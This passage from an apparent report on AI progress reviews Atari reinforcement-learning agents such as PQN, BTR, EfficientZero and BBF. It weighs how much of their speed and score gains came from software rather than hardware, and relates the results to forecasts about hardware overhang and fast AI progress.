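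Rainbow finished in a little under half the time but used more than three times as many GPU-hours. Stooke and Abbeel found one likely reason in A2C. They compared the update calculated from a whole batch with that from half of it. In small batches, the two halves produced unrelated updates to the network, so each contributed something. In larger batches, the two updates were increasingly similar, so much of the extra calculation was redundant. A run with large batches therefore needs somewhat more play to reach the same score.

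### Uber's genetic algorithm

Most neural networks learn from gradients, which are calculations of how each number in the network should change to improve the result. *Deep Neuroevolution* (Such, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) describes a genetic algorithm, developed at Uber, that doesn't use gradients. It starts with 1,000 random networks and has each one play a full game. The highest scorers become parents. The algorithm then fills the next generation with copies of randomly chosen parents, making small random changes to each copy, and carries over the best network unchanged.

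On a desktop with 4 GPUs and 48 CPU cores, this took about 4 hours per game. According to Such and colleagues, DQN takes 7 to 10 days to reach comparable performance, and A3C takes about 4 days. Of the 13 games they tested, A3C had the best score on four, while DQN, the genetic algorithm and a related evolutionary method each had the best score on three. The genetic algorithm outscored DQN on six.

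The genetic algorithm used a billion frames of play, five times as many as DQN, but it does very little computation per step. It runs the network once to choose an action and learns nothing until the game is over. DQN also runs the network once to act, but then trains on about eight stored steps, each of which takes roughly as much computation as four runs of the network. DQN therefore does the equivalent of about 33 runs per step, compared with one for the genetic algorithm. Since both agents use the same network, the genetic algorithm needed, by a rough estimate, less than a sixth of DQN's total arithmetic despite the extra play. SimPLe made the opposite trade, using more compute to reduce the amount of play.

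This saves compute as well as time, though some of the speed comes from the desktop's four GPUs. The saving means less on games that DQN plays badly, and there are some among those tested. Such and colleagues found that random search, which just tries random networks and keeps the best, beat DQN on 3 of the 13 games and A3C on 6. In Skiing and Venture, the first generation of the genetic algorithm contained a network better than DQN's final one. The genetic algorithm's final score in Skiing was the highest they knew of, but overall the algorithm played about as well as the older methods.

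*Accelerating Deep Neuroevolution* (Clune, Stanley and Such, 2018) describes the steps that led to the four-hour figure. The original program took about an hour on a cluster of 720 CPU cores. The same run takes 16 hours on the 48 cores of one desktop, about as expected with one-fifteenth as many cores. Moving the networks to the GPUs reduced this to 8 hours. A single small network runs faster on a CPU, so the gain came only when the program sent many different networks to the GPU together. Custom code for the GPUs and the emulator reduced the time to 4 hours.

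None of these steps changed how the agents learn. The desktop was also four times slower than the cluster, so the achievement was lowering the cost of a run. The faster code did eventually lead to better play, but indirectly. The lower cost let the Uber group run a long search for better settings, which raised the scores on most games.

### Amdahl's law and the game emulator

During this work the GPUs became so fast that the Atari emulators could not keep up with them. Clune and colleagues had to rewrite the link between the emulator and the rest of the program, which made the emulator about three times faster. They had met a general limit on speedups, known as Amdahl's law after the computer designer Gene Amdahl:

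speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the running time that an improvement affects, and s is how many times faster that share becomes. Suppose training takes ten hours, nine for the network and one for the emulator. Making the network ten times faster makes training 5.3 times faster, and making the network a hundred times faster makes training 9.2 times faster. Even if the network took no time, the emulator would still take an hour, so training could never be more than ten times faster.

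The speed of the Atari emulator limited how much faster DQN's training could become. As mentioned in the first section, Kaiser and colleagues measured about 0.4 milliseconds per emulator step. At that speed, the 50 million steps in a standard run take 5.6 hours if only one copy of the game is running. DQN trained for eight days, or 192 hours, so the emulator accounted for about 3% of the time. A better learning method could therefore have made training on that much play at most about 35 times faster.

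Researchers have worked around this limit by running many copies of the game at once, as A3C does, or by speeding up the emulator. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through GPU Atari Emulation* (2019) moved the emulator onto the GPU. Running more copies takes more hardware, and speeding up the emulator improves the code but not the learning method. A learning method that lowers only c leaves the limit in place. It can reduce emulator time only by lowering N, since an agent that needs a tenth as much play needs a tenth as much emulator time.

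### PQN: Q-learning without the memory

In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) started from DQN and removed two parts that help stabilize its training, the replay memory and the target network. The target network is an older copy of the network that later versions of DQN use to calculate the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Without this copy, every update also moves the target that the network is trained to match, and learning can become unstable.

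Their agent, PQN, stays stable by using layer normalization, which rescales the numbers inside each layer of the network so that their average and spread stay the same. Gallici and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this makes the updates converge if the layers are wide enough and the method also mildly penalizes large values in the network. PQN plays many copies of a game at once and learns from the newest steps, so it can discard them afterwards.

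In one test they gave PQN back a replay memory of a million steps. The final score was the same, but training took about six times as long, probably because the GPU had to keep fetching scattered items from some 30 gigabytes of memory. The comparison is unusually clean because only one component changed. It shows that an idea about how to learn, in this case learning without a replay memory, can make training about six times faster, although most of the gain seems to come through u, because the GPU avoids slow memory access.

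PQN plays 200 million frames in about an hour and matches Rainbow's median score after another half hour. Gallici and colleagues give Rainbow's training time as three days and conclude that PQN is 50 times faster. PQN needs about one and a half times as much play as Rainbow to match its score, so N went up. The factor of 50 also depends heavily on which Rainbow implementation is the baseline. Stooke and Abbeel had run a slightly simplified Rainbow in 14.1 hours on a single GPU from 2016, and PQN is about nine times faster than that.

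### Strong play on a desktop PC

The agents so far mostly reached familiar scores sooner, but BTR, presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, also scores much higher. Clark, Towers and colleagues built it in *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) by adding six published techniques to Rainbow, which itself combined six improvements to DQN. On a desktop PC with an RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, BTR trains on 200 million frames in 11.5 hours, compared with 35 hours for Rainbow. Its interquartile mean over 60 games, which averages the middle half of the results, is 736%, compared with 185% for Rainbow.

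Clark and colleagues also trained BTR on three Nintendo Wii games with 3D graphics. It completed the final level of *Super Mario Galaxy*, regularly won on a notoriously hard *Mario Kart* track, and defeated every opponent in a *Mortal Kombat* endurance mode. Rainbow stopped improving before it completed any of these tasks.

Of all the results here, this one comes closest to the evidence required for the forecasters' argument, because BTR became a far better agent in less time, on the same desktop and with the same amount of play. Its fourfold lead in score should be discounted somewhat, since the Rainbow in this comparison is a compact reimplementation. On five games for which Clark and colleagues also list the original, full Rainbow, BTR averages 774% and full Rainbow 358%, which is still a large improvement, by a factor of about two.

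BTR almost certainly used more compute than Rainbow. Its most important component is a deeper network from 2018 called Impala. Judging by the published layer sizes, BTR's network needs about 200 million multiplications to process one screen, while the older network that Rainbow uses needs about 10 million. BTR trains on half as many stored steps, since it makes 781,000 updates of 256 steps, compared with Rainbow's 12.5 million updates of 32. Altogether, BTR does roughly ten times as much arithmetic as Rainbow in a third of the time.

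BTR performs about 30 times as many operations per second as Rainbow on the same machine. Since BTR cannot use more than 100% of the GPU's capacity, Rainbow can have used no more than about 3%. BTR uses the idle capacity by playing 64 games at once and making a few large updates instead of many small ones. Without these changes, training would take more than four times as long, though the scores would be slightly higher.

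BTR is thus a small, real example of a hardware overhang. The desktop could already support a much stronger agent but lacked the software. The overhang was largely wasted capacity, though, and once a program uses that capacity, the gain can't be repeated. No single new idea produced the gain. Impala more than doubled the score, but it was seven years old by the time BTR appeared at the conference, and the other techniques mostly added less. The pattern is closer to Hanson's picture of many modest improvements than to Yudkowsky's picture of a few deep ideas.

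More compute still led to higher scores. Dreamer-v3, an agent that learns a model of the game, reached 960% on the same measure. Clark and colleagues estimate that it takes 7.7 days to train on an A100, a data-centre GPU, compared with 0.9 days for BTR.

"Beyond the Rainbow" also timed identical BTR code on five machines, and the results show why comparisons of training times need caution. A desktop with an RTX 4090 was fastest, at 11.5 hours. A server with an H100, a much more expensive GPU, took 15 hours, and one with an A100 took 22. Two desktops with older parts took 32 and 52 hours. The bottleneck was running the games, so a fast CPU mattered more than a powerful GPU, as Amdahl's law would suggest. The slowest machine took 4.5 times as long as the fastest, a bigger difference than the one between Rainbow and BTR.

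### A better network for PQN

PQN and BTR make different trades. When Clark and colleagues compared them on an A100, PQN took 2 hours to play 400 million frames and averaged 386% on five games. BTR took 22 hours for half as many frames and averaged 1,218%. (Both scores are higher than they would otherwise be, because the agents received a signal whenever they lost a life.)

Kooi, Yang and François-Lavet (2025), in *Hadamax Encoding*, narrowed the gap by changing only the part of PQN's network that processes the screen. Each layer now has two parallel halves that receive the same input, and the network multiplies their outputs together number by number. It then keeps the strongest signal in each small region of the image. Kooi and colleagues also replaced the function that decides how strongly each unit responds.

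The rest of PQN and all its settings stayed the same. After 200 million frames, the median score over 57 games was 80% higher than the original PQN's. The new agent matched Rainbow's median after about 90 million frames, compared with about 260 million for PQN, and still trained more than ten times faster than Rainbow. The same change improved another agent, Categorical DQN, by about 70% on ten games.

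This is better evidence for a software insight than a bundle like BTR, because one compact change helped two different agents without retuning. But the parallel halves roughly double the arithmetic in each layer, and the network processes the image at more positions than PQN's does, so c rose as N fell. The 80% increase is also much smaller than the jump that Byrnes or Yudkowsky describes.

### The hardware behind each result

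The scores below come from different sets of games and different testing rules, so they are comparable only within a row.

| Agent | Hardware | Time per game | Score | Compared with | Same hardware? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 16 CPU cores | 4 days | Median 117%, 57 games | DQN: one K40 GPU, 8 days, median 48% | No, but DQN had the chip with the higher peak speed |
| Distributed A3C | 768 CPU cores | 21 minutes | Same as on one machine | Single-machine version: 24 cores, 10 hours | No, 32 times as many cores |
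| DQN, run by Stooke and Abbeel | One P100 GPU, 5 CPU cores | 8.3 hours | Median 140%, 49 games | Standard DQN: about 10 days, median 96% | No, a newer GPU |
| Uber's genetic algorithm | 4 GPUs, 48 CPU cores | About 4 hours | Better than DQN on 6 of 13 games | DQN: 7 to 10 days | No, four GPUs against one |
| PQN | One A100 GPU | 2 hours | Interquartile mean 386%, 5 games | BTR: one A100 GPU, 22 hours, 1,218% | Same GPU, but different supporting code |
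| BTR | Desktop PC with one RTX 4090 GPU | 11.5 hours | Interquartile mean 736%, 60 games | Rainbow: 35 hours, 185% | Yes for the times; Rainbow's scores come from earlier runs |
| PQN with the Hadamax network | GPU | Less than a tenth of Rainbow's | Median 80% above PQN's, 57 games | PQN, same number of frames | Kooi and colleagues trained both agents; Rainbow's scores come from its original paper |

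## Atari agents that learn from less play

Most of the agents in the last section trained on 200 million frames per game. Other researchers have limited how much an agent can play. The Atari 100k test allows only 100,000 steps, or about two hours of play, on each of 26 games. The human tester whose score defines 100% practised for about as long, so an agent that scores 100% has, in a narrow sense, learned as fast as a person. SimPLe's median score was 14%. Two years later EfficientZero passed 100%, and in 2023 BBF came close to 100% with far less hardware than EfficientZero.

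These agents trained for fewer steps (N in the formula for training time), largely by doing more computation per step (c), so learning from less play may not reduce total compute.

### More updates from the same play

DQN and Rainbow update their networks once every four steps. This schedule makes sense when an emulator can generate new play with little compute, but it leaves much of the information in each step unused when the agent has only two hours of play.

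SimPLe practised inside a simulator that it learned from its own play. Van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, pointed out that such a simulator holds no more information than the play it came from. A replay memory holds the same information without the simulator's errors, and reading from it takes very little computation. They suspected that Rainbow would do as well as SimPLe if it used its memory more. They had it update once per step, count rewards up to 20 steps ahead instead of 3, and start learning after 1,600 steps instead of 20,000. The retuned Rainbow matched SimPLe's median after 70,000 steps and was about 25% ahead at 100,000. It replayed 3.2 million stored steps, while SimPLe practised on 15.2 million simulated ones.

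Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, went further, to eight updates per step, 32 times the usual number. The resulting agent is the retuned Rainbow from the first section, which split the 26 games evenly with SimPLe. It needed less than a day on eight CPU cores, while SimPLe needed more than three weeks. It also outscored SimPLe 25 to 17 in Freeway, the game in which SimPLe's simulator had seemed to help most, with a tenfold saving in play.

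Learning from less play took more computation. Kielak reports that in some games, such as Pong and Hero, more frequent updates give the same results with 5 to 10% of the usual play. At 32 times as many updates per step, a tenth of the play means 3.2 times as many updates in total, and a twentieth means 1.6 times as many.

Neither change was a new idea about learning. In *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, Dorner (2021) estimates that the play needed to reach a given Atari score halved every 10 to 18 months. But Dorner sees the retuned Rainbow results more as a sign of new interest in short runs than of conceptual progress. The scores were also still low, with a median of 20% for Kielak's Rainbow.

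### EfficientZero

Van Hasselt and colleagues thought a learned model would be more useful for choosing actions than for producing practice material. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, which uses a learned model to look ahead. EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind program that extended AlphaZero's method to games whose rules the program has to learn. MuZero has three connected networks.

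1. The representation network turns recent screens into a list of numbers, called the state.
2. The dynamics network takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next state.
3. The prediction network takes a state and estimates how promising each action is and how much reward is still to come.

Together they let the program explore imagined futures before it acts, using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The search starts from the current state and follows one line of imagined actions at a time, going one step further into unexplored territory on each pass. At every fork it takes the action with the highest value of

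Q(s, a) + 1.25 × P(s, a) × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to a)

Q is the average result of that action in the search so far, and P is the probability the prediction network gives it. Suppose "left" has Q = 0.5, P = 0.7 and 8 visits, and "right" has Q = 0.4, P = 0.3 and 1 visit. The formula gives about 0.79 for left and 0.96 for right, so the search tries right next, although left has the better average result so far. The search therefore visits promising actions most often but still tries the others. After 50 passes, the visit counts are usually a better guide to play than the network's initial probabilities. The program uses these counts to choose its action and trains the prediction network to match them.

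MuZero does poorly when it has only two hours of play to learn from. When Ye and colleagues trained it under the Atari 100k rules, its median human-normalized score was 23%. They identified three problems and made one change to address each.

The main problem was that the dynamics network had too little to learn from. MuZero trains it only through predictions of reward, value and action, and in many games rewards are rare. Yet every step of play also shows what the next screen looks like. EfficientZero converts that screen into a state and trains the dynamics network to predict it, up to five steps ahead. The error in this prediction, which training tries to reduce, is called the consistency loss. A state contains at least several hundred numbers, so each step provides far more feedback than a single reward. The program could make the loss small by giving every screen the same state, but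 it would then be unable to predict rewards. EfficientZero also guards against this by adjusting only the prediction when reducing this loss, leaving the state computed from the real screen fixed.

The next problem concerned the timing of rewards. To judge a line of k imagined actions, the search adds up the predicted rewards and the value of the final state:

Q = r₀ + γ r₁ + … + γ^(k−1) r_(k−1) + γ^k v_k

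MuZero predicts the reward at each step separately. In Pong, it is easy to see that a player who stands still will miss the ball, but hard to tell on exactly which frame the point will be lost. EfficientZero therefore predicts the sum of the rewards over the steps it looks ahead, which Ye and colleagues call the value prefix, so it can predict the lost point without knowing the exact frame.

The remaining problem was old play. MuZero trains its value estimates on stored rewards, but an agent with little data has to reuse play from a time when it was much worse. The rewards that followed a clumsy move are a poor guide to what the current agent would earn. EfficientZero trains on

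u₀ + γ u₁ + … + γ^(l−1) u_(l−1) + γ^l v

where the u terms are stored rewards and v is a new estimate, from a fresh search, of what the current agent would earn from that point on. For recent play, l is 5. It falls by one for every 30,000 training steps that have passed since, but never below 1. For play from 65,000 training steps ago, l is 3, so the target uses three old rewards and leaves the rest to the new search. Ye and colleagues call this off-policy correction, a policy being an agent's way of choosing actions.

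### The median of 116%

People often cite EfficientZero's median as 116% of the human score, but Ye and colleagues give that figure only once, and their abstract and tables give 109%. Part of the discrepancy comes from one game, Qbert. With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th best results, which here are Pong, at 116%, and Qbert. The main table gives 13,782 points for Qbert, or 102%, which makes the median 109%. The three training runs in the appendix average 14,449 points, or 107%, which makes the median about 112%, still short of 116%. EfficientZero reached only 74% on the next game down, Freeway. If it had done no better on Qbert, the median would have been 95%.

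EfficientZero's "human-level" performance is an average over very uneven results. It beat the human tester on 14 of the 26 games and scored below half the human level on 11. A score of about 1,430% in Breakout raised its mean a lot, to 194%. Results also varied a good deal between runs, with scores of 15,031, 18,422 and 43,220 in the three Asterix runs. The overall improvement still holds, since the best earlier agent, SPR, had a median of 42%.

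To find out which changes mattered, Ye and colleagues removed them one at a time. This kind of test is called an ablation.

| Version | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero, trained on two hours of play | 56.2% | 22.7% |
| EfficientZero without the consistency loss | 88.1% | 34.0% |
| EfficientZero without the value prefix | 148.2% | 55.2% |
| EfficientZero without off-policy correction | 147.5% | 83.6% |
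| Full EfficientZero | 194.3% | 109.0% |

As discussed in section two, if one insight had produced a large gain, removing it should undo most of that gain. The consistency loss comes close to meeting this test, since removing it eliminates 106 of the 138 points by which EfficientZero's mean exceeds MuZero's, or 77%. Removing the value prefix eliminates 33% of the gain, and removing off-policy correction eliminates 34%. These shares total 144%, so the changes must strengthen one another.

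SPR had used nearly the same consistency loss a little earlier in an agent without tree search, and its median was 42%. EfficientZero, which has tree search, had a median of 34% without the loss. The large jump came when Ye and colleagues combined the loss with tree search. This fits Yudkowsky's picture in that a compact idea made a great difference, but the idea was powerful only because MuZero already existed.

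Nobody fully understands why the consistency loss works so well. When Ye and colleagues trained an extra network to turn predicted states back into pictures of the game, the pictures were recognizable several steps ahead only with the loss. A well-known forum essay from 2021, *EfficientZero*, nevertheless describes the benefit as puzzling. Much of what happens on a screen doesn't affect the score, so a network that learns to predict all of it could waste its capacity. The reason for using the value prefix is better established. On a fixed set of Pong games, the network that predicted rewards one by one fitted its training data more closely but made much larger errors on new data, which suggests that it was memorizing the timing of points.

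### BBF

*Bigger, Better, Faster* (Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2023) examines whether a larger network helps when play is scarce. Its agent, BBF, was built from SR-SPR, a descendant of Rainbow, mostly with techniques that other researchers had already published. BBF does not use tree search.

Enlarging the network alone did not work. SR-SPR scored best at its standard width or twice that, and its scores collapsed as the network grew further. A large network trained repeatedly on the same two hours of play starts to memorize them. BBF widens the Impala network, which BTR also uses, to four times its normal width and updates it eight times per step. Most of BBF's other components keep the larger network and frequent updates from hurting its scores.

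The most drastic change is the periodic reset. Agents tend to fit their earliest experience too closely and then have trouble learning from what comes later. To counter this, BBF replaces the weights in the final layers of its network with random numbers and moves those in the earlier layers halfway towards random values. It does this every 40,000 updates, or about 20 times in a full run of 800,000. The agent keeps its replay memory, so it can quickly relearn from its stored experience.

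After each reset, BBF also changes how far ahead it looks. Like A3C, it adds up the actual rewards from the next n steps, then uses the network's estimate for the rest. A larger n lets a reward affect the estimates for earlier actions sooner, which speeds up learning but makes the final estimates less accurate. BBF therefore lowers n from 10 to 3 over the first 10,000 updates after a reset, to learn quickly at first and then correct the errors. Over the same period, it raises the discount γ from 0.97 to 0.997. Rewards count for roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps into the future, so this extends the range from about 33 steps to about 333, or from about two seconds of play to 22.

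Schwarzer and colleagues also ran ablations. Removing either the resets or the predictive loss that BBF inherits from SPR lowered the score substantially. The two most successful agents on this test, which otherwise have little in common, therefore both depend on learning to predict their own future states. Gentler resets, a fixed n and a fixed γ all made BBF worse. So did removing weight decay, a penalty that keeps the numbers in the network small, especially with more updates per step. A target network, which some earlier low-data agents lacked, became essential once the network was large. Removing the noise that SR-SPR adds to its network made no clear difference to the score and avoided a 2.5-fold increase in arithmetic.

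BBF's score depends on the type of average. Its interquartile mean is 104.5%, slightly above EfficientZero's 102.0%, but its median is 91.7%. It beats the human tester on 12 games, while EfficientZero does so on 14. BBF's figures are more reliable because they average 50 runs per game, while EfficientZero's average only three.

More frequent updates do not explain the progress by themselves. Multiplying the updates per step by the number of stored steps in each update shows how often an agent goes over its play:

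| Agent | Updates per step | Stored steps per update | Uses of each step | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow, retuned by van Hasselt and colleagues | 1 | 32 | 32 | 19% |
| Rainbow, retuned by Kielak | 8 | 32 | 256 | 20% |
| EfficientZero | 1.2 | 256 | 307 | 109% |
| BBF | 8 | 32 | 256 | 92% |

Kielak's Rainbow used each step as often as BBF does but reached only 20%. It had done best with eight updates per step, so more repetition would not have helped. The newer agents learn much more from the same repetition. The new techniques in BBF are largely ways to use more compute on two hours of play without ruining what the agent learns.

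### The compute behind two hours of play

DQN's standard run has 50 million steps. With one update every four steps, that makes 12.5 million updates. BBF makes eight updates on each of 100,000 steps, or 800,000 in all. Both learn from 32 stored steps per update, and Schwarzer and colleagues found that their scores are roughly equal. The comparison then goes as follows:

- BBF needs 500 times less play (50 million / 100,000).
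- It makes about 16 times fewer updates (12.5 million / 800,000).
- Its network needs roughly 80 times as much arithmetic per screen.
- In total it does about 5 times as much arithmetic as DQN (80 / 16).

The factor of 80 is an estimate. The arithmetic in this kind of layer grows with the number of inputs times the number of outputs, so a network four times as wide needs about 16 times as much. The Impala network at normal width takes about 50 million multiplications per screen, so BBF's version, which is four times as wide, takes about 800 million. DQN's network takes about 10 million. (BTR uses the Impala network at double width, which gives the 200 million in the last section.) The estimate leaves out BBF's predictive loss, which adds more arithmetic.

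By this count BBF's compute-equivalent gain over DQN is about one fifth, so on this measure it is worse than DQN. A version of BBF with two updates per step instead of eight does somewhat better. It reached DQN's final score over 55 games in fewer than 200,000 steps. That took at most 400,000 updates, or about 2.5 times DQN's arithmetic.

EfficientZero's network is small, but the agent uses a lot of computation for each step it plays. Training makes 120,000 updates, each on 256 stored positions, for a total of about 31 million positions. The agent reruns its search for nearly all of them with its latest network, and each search has 50 passes. That comes to at least 1.5 billion simulated steps for 100,000 real ones.

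Schwarzer and colleagues also compared the GPU time used by several low-data agents, including IRIS, which trains inside a simulator built on a transformer.

| Agent | Hardware and time per game | GPU-hours | Interquartile mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRIS | Half an A100 for a week | 84 | 50% |
| SR-SPR | A quarter of an A100 for 24 hours | 6 | 63% |
| EfficientZero | 4 GPUs and about 512 CPU cores for 8.5 hours | 34 | 102% |
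| BBF | Half an A100 and one CPU for 10 hours | 5 | 105% |

Ye and colleagues themselves report that EfficientZero took 7 hours on four GPUs, or 28 GPU-hours. By either figure, BBF matches EfficientZero on a fraction of the hardware.

BBF looks much less efficient with computing time when compared with agents that have no limit on play. Stooke and Abbeel ran all of DQN's training in 8.3 hours on a P100, a far slower chip than an A100. PQN matched Rainbow's median score, which is well above DQN's, after about an hour and a half on a GPU. It needed about 260 million frames, roughly 650 times as much play as BBF. PQN is therefore the better choice for someone who has a fast emulator and wants a good Atari player soon, while BBF is better where play is limited.

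The comparison between BBF and SR-SPR is more favourable to the forecasters' argument. Both agents had two hours of play and about the same GPU time, but BBF scored 105% and SR-SPR scored 63%. In these tests, larger networks made SR-SPR worse, so it could not have closed the gap by using one. BBF also continues to improve with more play. SimPLe's early lead had disappeared by 500,000 steps, but BBF with two updates per step kept improving up to a million steps, where it matched the score Rainbow reaches after 20 million.

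This is a real gain from software on nearly fixed hardware, but it is modest next to the forecasts in section two and came from several techniques combined. Over a longer period, the hardware was not fixed. Between 2019 and 2023, the interquartile mean rose from 18% for Van Hasselt and colleagues' Rainbow to 105% for BBF, but most of that rise came with several hundred times as much compute per game. BBF makes eight times as many updates as Rainbow, with a network that needs perhaps 80 times the arithmetic.

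### Is this human-level learning?

The choice of games in Atari 100k makes the agents look more capable than they are across Atari games generally. It leaves out games like Montezuma's Revenge, in which a player has to do many things right before receiving any reward, so an agent that learns from rewards has almost nothing to learn from. Schwarzer and colleagues tried BBF on 29 games outside the test and found them significantly harder, although BBF still did about as well on them as DQN does with 500 times as much play. BBF's design choices generally helped even more on these games than on the original 26, so its performance is not just a result of tuning to the test.

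Both agents also remain far below human level on some games in the test. In Private Eye, the human tester scored 69,571 points, EfficientZero 97 and BBF 41. In Seaquest, both agents reached about 3% of the human level. According to Schwarzer and colleagues, no agent had reached human level on all 26 games without far more than two hours of play.

In another respect the comparison is unfair to the agents. Their neural networks start with random values, so they have to learn even that the screen contains objects. The human tester already knew that balls bounce and that enemies should be avoided. In the experiment by Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues, people took about ten times as long to finish a game when they could not recognize its objects. If the same held for Atari, EfficientZero might already learn some of these games faster than a person without such prior knowledge.

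That would be a remarkable result, but limited evidence about general capability. People do well in unfamiliar situations largely because they bring knowledge with them, and Atari 100k doesn't let agents do that. Researchers train a separate network for each of the 26 games, so what one agent learns about balls and paddles in Pong doesn't help another learn Breakout. Byrnes's forecast concerns a system that could move from one line of work to another as a person does. Matching the tester's score on Pong after two hours is evidence of how fast an agent learns a single game, but the agents have not shown that they can use what they learn in one game to play another.

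### The forecasts of 2021

EfficientZero's reported 500-fold saving was in the amount of play, which is different from a saving in compute because simulated play takes little compute. The method excited some people who follow AI progress, and some commenters thought it would soon transform much larger problems. One confused play with compute, reasoning that if the 500-fold saving was real, it should take little compute to train an agent for Dota 2, a complex team game that had taken OpenAI enormous amounts of simulated play.

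The author of the essay *EfficientZero* made more careful predictions, expecting sample efficiency to improve by at least 25% after about six months and at least 100% within two years. The author also expected researchers to extend the method to all 57 Atari games with some success, and to larger video games, where it would work well. Within one to four years, they would shift their attention from single games to agents that handle many tasks. The author thought many more improvements could be found without a major conceptual breakthrough. Ye and colleagues had found three useful changes in one paper, each a modest step from existing work, which would be surprising if such changes were rare.

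The author graded these predictions a little over a year later. The prediction of quick gains was wrong, since EfficientZero still held the record. BBF appeared a few months after that, within the two-year period, but only equalled EfficientZero's score on the same amount of play. Its main advance over EfficientZero was that it needed less computation. BBF did extend strong low-data results to nearly the full set of Atari games, though with a different method.

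The prediction about many tasks was more accurate. The author pointed to Gato, a single agent that handles many kinds of tasks, and to DreamerV3, which does well on Atari 100k and several other tests and can find a diamond in Minecraft. Neither is derived from EfficientZero, so they support the general forecast more than the claim that this particular method would spread.

EfficientZero's search picks from a list of possible actions, which is a problem outside Atari because a robot's joint can move by any amount. Ye and colleagues therefore limited each joint to five settings. On three simple simulated tasks, EfficientZero did about as well as or better than a standard method that was given the exact positions of the parts, which EfficientZero had to work out from images. But the number of combinations grows quickly, from 25 for two joints to nearly ten million for ten. *EfficientZero V2*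 (2024) extended the approach to continuous control, where actions can take any value in a range.

The author judged that the evidence still supported the remaining prediction, that many improvements were still available without a breakthrough, but called the question subjective. BBF is some evidence for it. Like BTR, BBF combined many modest improvements, and it reached human level by one average without any fundamentally new idea.

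Atari may not be able to show much more of this kind of progress. As the essay points out, EfficientZero needed about 500 times less play than DQN had six years earlier. Another factor of 500 would leave an agent with less than 15 seconds of play, which is too short to learn the rules of many games with any learning method. Schwarzer and colleagues proposed aiming instead to match Rainbow's final score with only two hours of play.

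## How much of the progress in Atari, chess and Go came from software

BBF and BTR show what new software achieved in a few comparisons with older agents. Atari agents have improved since 2013, and chess and Go programs had been improving for decades before that, but the machines running them also became faster. Several studies try to estimate how much of this progress came from software. Some hold one input fixed, such as the amount of play. Others test a new program on an old machine, or an old program on a new one.

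### Atari with a fixed amount of play

Dorner's 2021 study of Atari is the most systematic. He collected training curves, which show how an agent's score rises as it plays more frames, from published papers rather than training agents himself. He picked a target, such as DQN's median score over 57 games, and read off how many frames each later agent needed to reach it. An agent that needs half as many frames counts as twice as sample-efficient. To fit a trend, Dorner used the best figure known at the date of each paper, even if that paper had not improved on it, so a long stretch without progress slows the trend.

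With DQN's score as the target, sample efficiency doubled every 11 months. With the scores of three later versions of DQN as targets, it doubled every 10, 15 and 18 months. BBF, which came out two years after the study, allows a rough check of whether the trend continued. The version of BBF with two updates per step matched DQN's final score with about 1/250 as much play. That is about eight doublings in the eight years from 2015 to 2023, so the trend seems to have continued at about one doubling a year. However, that version did more arithmetic than DQN, so it saved no compute.

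Dorner also estimated how much of the rise in scores came from longer training. Without a limit on training, the best median score doubled about every 12 months. Among agents limited to 200 million frames, it doubled every 23 months. In one year, the best score therefore rose by a factor of 2 without the limit and by a factor of 2^(12/23), or about 1.44, with it. Longer training accounts for the remaining factor of 1.39, so longer training and other improvements each contributed roughly half. The trends are based on few data points, and Dorner calls their slopes fairly uncertain.

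Software cannot be credited with its entire half of the progress, because agents that play the same number of frames may still use more compute, either by having larger networks or by training on each frame more often. The other half also depended partly on software, because only newer agents could make use of the additional play. Training DQN on billions of frames would have taken far too long, and its learning curve gives little reason to think it would have scored much higher.

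A later result suggests that progress at 200 million frames continued. Fan, Xiao and Huang (2021), in *GDI*, built an agent that plays in many styles, some much more random than others, and learns during training which styles produce the most useful experience. Its median score was 1,146%, compared with the 731% Dorner gives for MuZero in November 2019 with the same number of frames. At one doubling every 23 months, that rise should take 15 months. It took between 14 and 25, depending on which month of 2021 is used for the newer agent, so progress either kept pace or slowed somewhat.

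### Where the 1,900-fold speedup came from

Agents with no limit on play had meanwhile begun to use enormous amounts of it. The most ambitious projects went from 200 million frames per game in 2015 to 90 billion a few years later, a 450-fold increase. At normal speed, that is a change from 39 days of continuous play to nearly 48 years. Training nevertheless took less time, as Dorner's figures show:

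| Agent | Date | Frames per game | Training time | Frames per second, relative to DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 9.5 days | 1 |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 217 |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 5 days | 356 |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 12 hours | 1,900 |

MuZero trained on 100 times as many frames as DQN in a nineteenth of the time, which gives the factor of 1,900. This speedup came mostly from more and faster machines. Ape-X and R2D2 were fast because hundreds of CPU cores played in parallel, and MuZero used tens of TPUs, chips that Google designs for neural networks. MuZero also searches ahead before each move, so it does far more computation per step than DQN. In the formula for training time, c therefore went up. T fell only because the hardware's capacity H, perhaps together with the share in use u, rose by much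 more.

### Bursts, tuning and the limits of the trend

Sample efficiency improved less evenly than a smooth exponential curve suggests. It barely improved in 2016. In 2017, researchers introduced distributional methods, which predict the whole range of rewards an action might bring instead of only the average. Sample efficiency then improved rapidly as others refined the idea and combined it with existing techniques. Dorner suggests that a breakthrough may make new easy improvements possible after researchers have used up the old ones.

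Distributional methods are the closest thing in his data to a single insight with large effects, but those effects took time to appear. C51, the agent that introduced the idea, needed only slightly less play than an agent published more than a year and a half earlier. The large gains came from later work, and after mid-2018 several of the leading agents no longer used distributional methods.

Tuning is a bigger problem for anyone measuring insights. Under Dorner's method, retuning Rainbow for short runs counts as a more than tenfold gain in sample efficiency. Designers also paid little attention to sample efficiency in the early years because they could easily simulate more play, so some of the measured trend may reflect their growing interest in it. Dorner could not correct for this because he did not rerun the agents. Gains from tuning probably run out, and good settings for one task often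 do not suit another.

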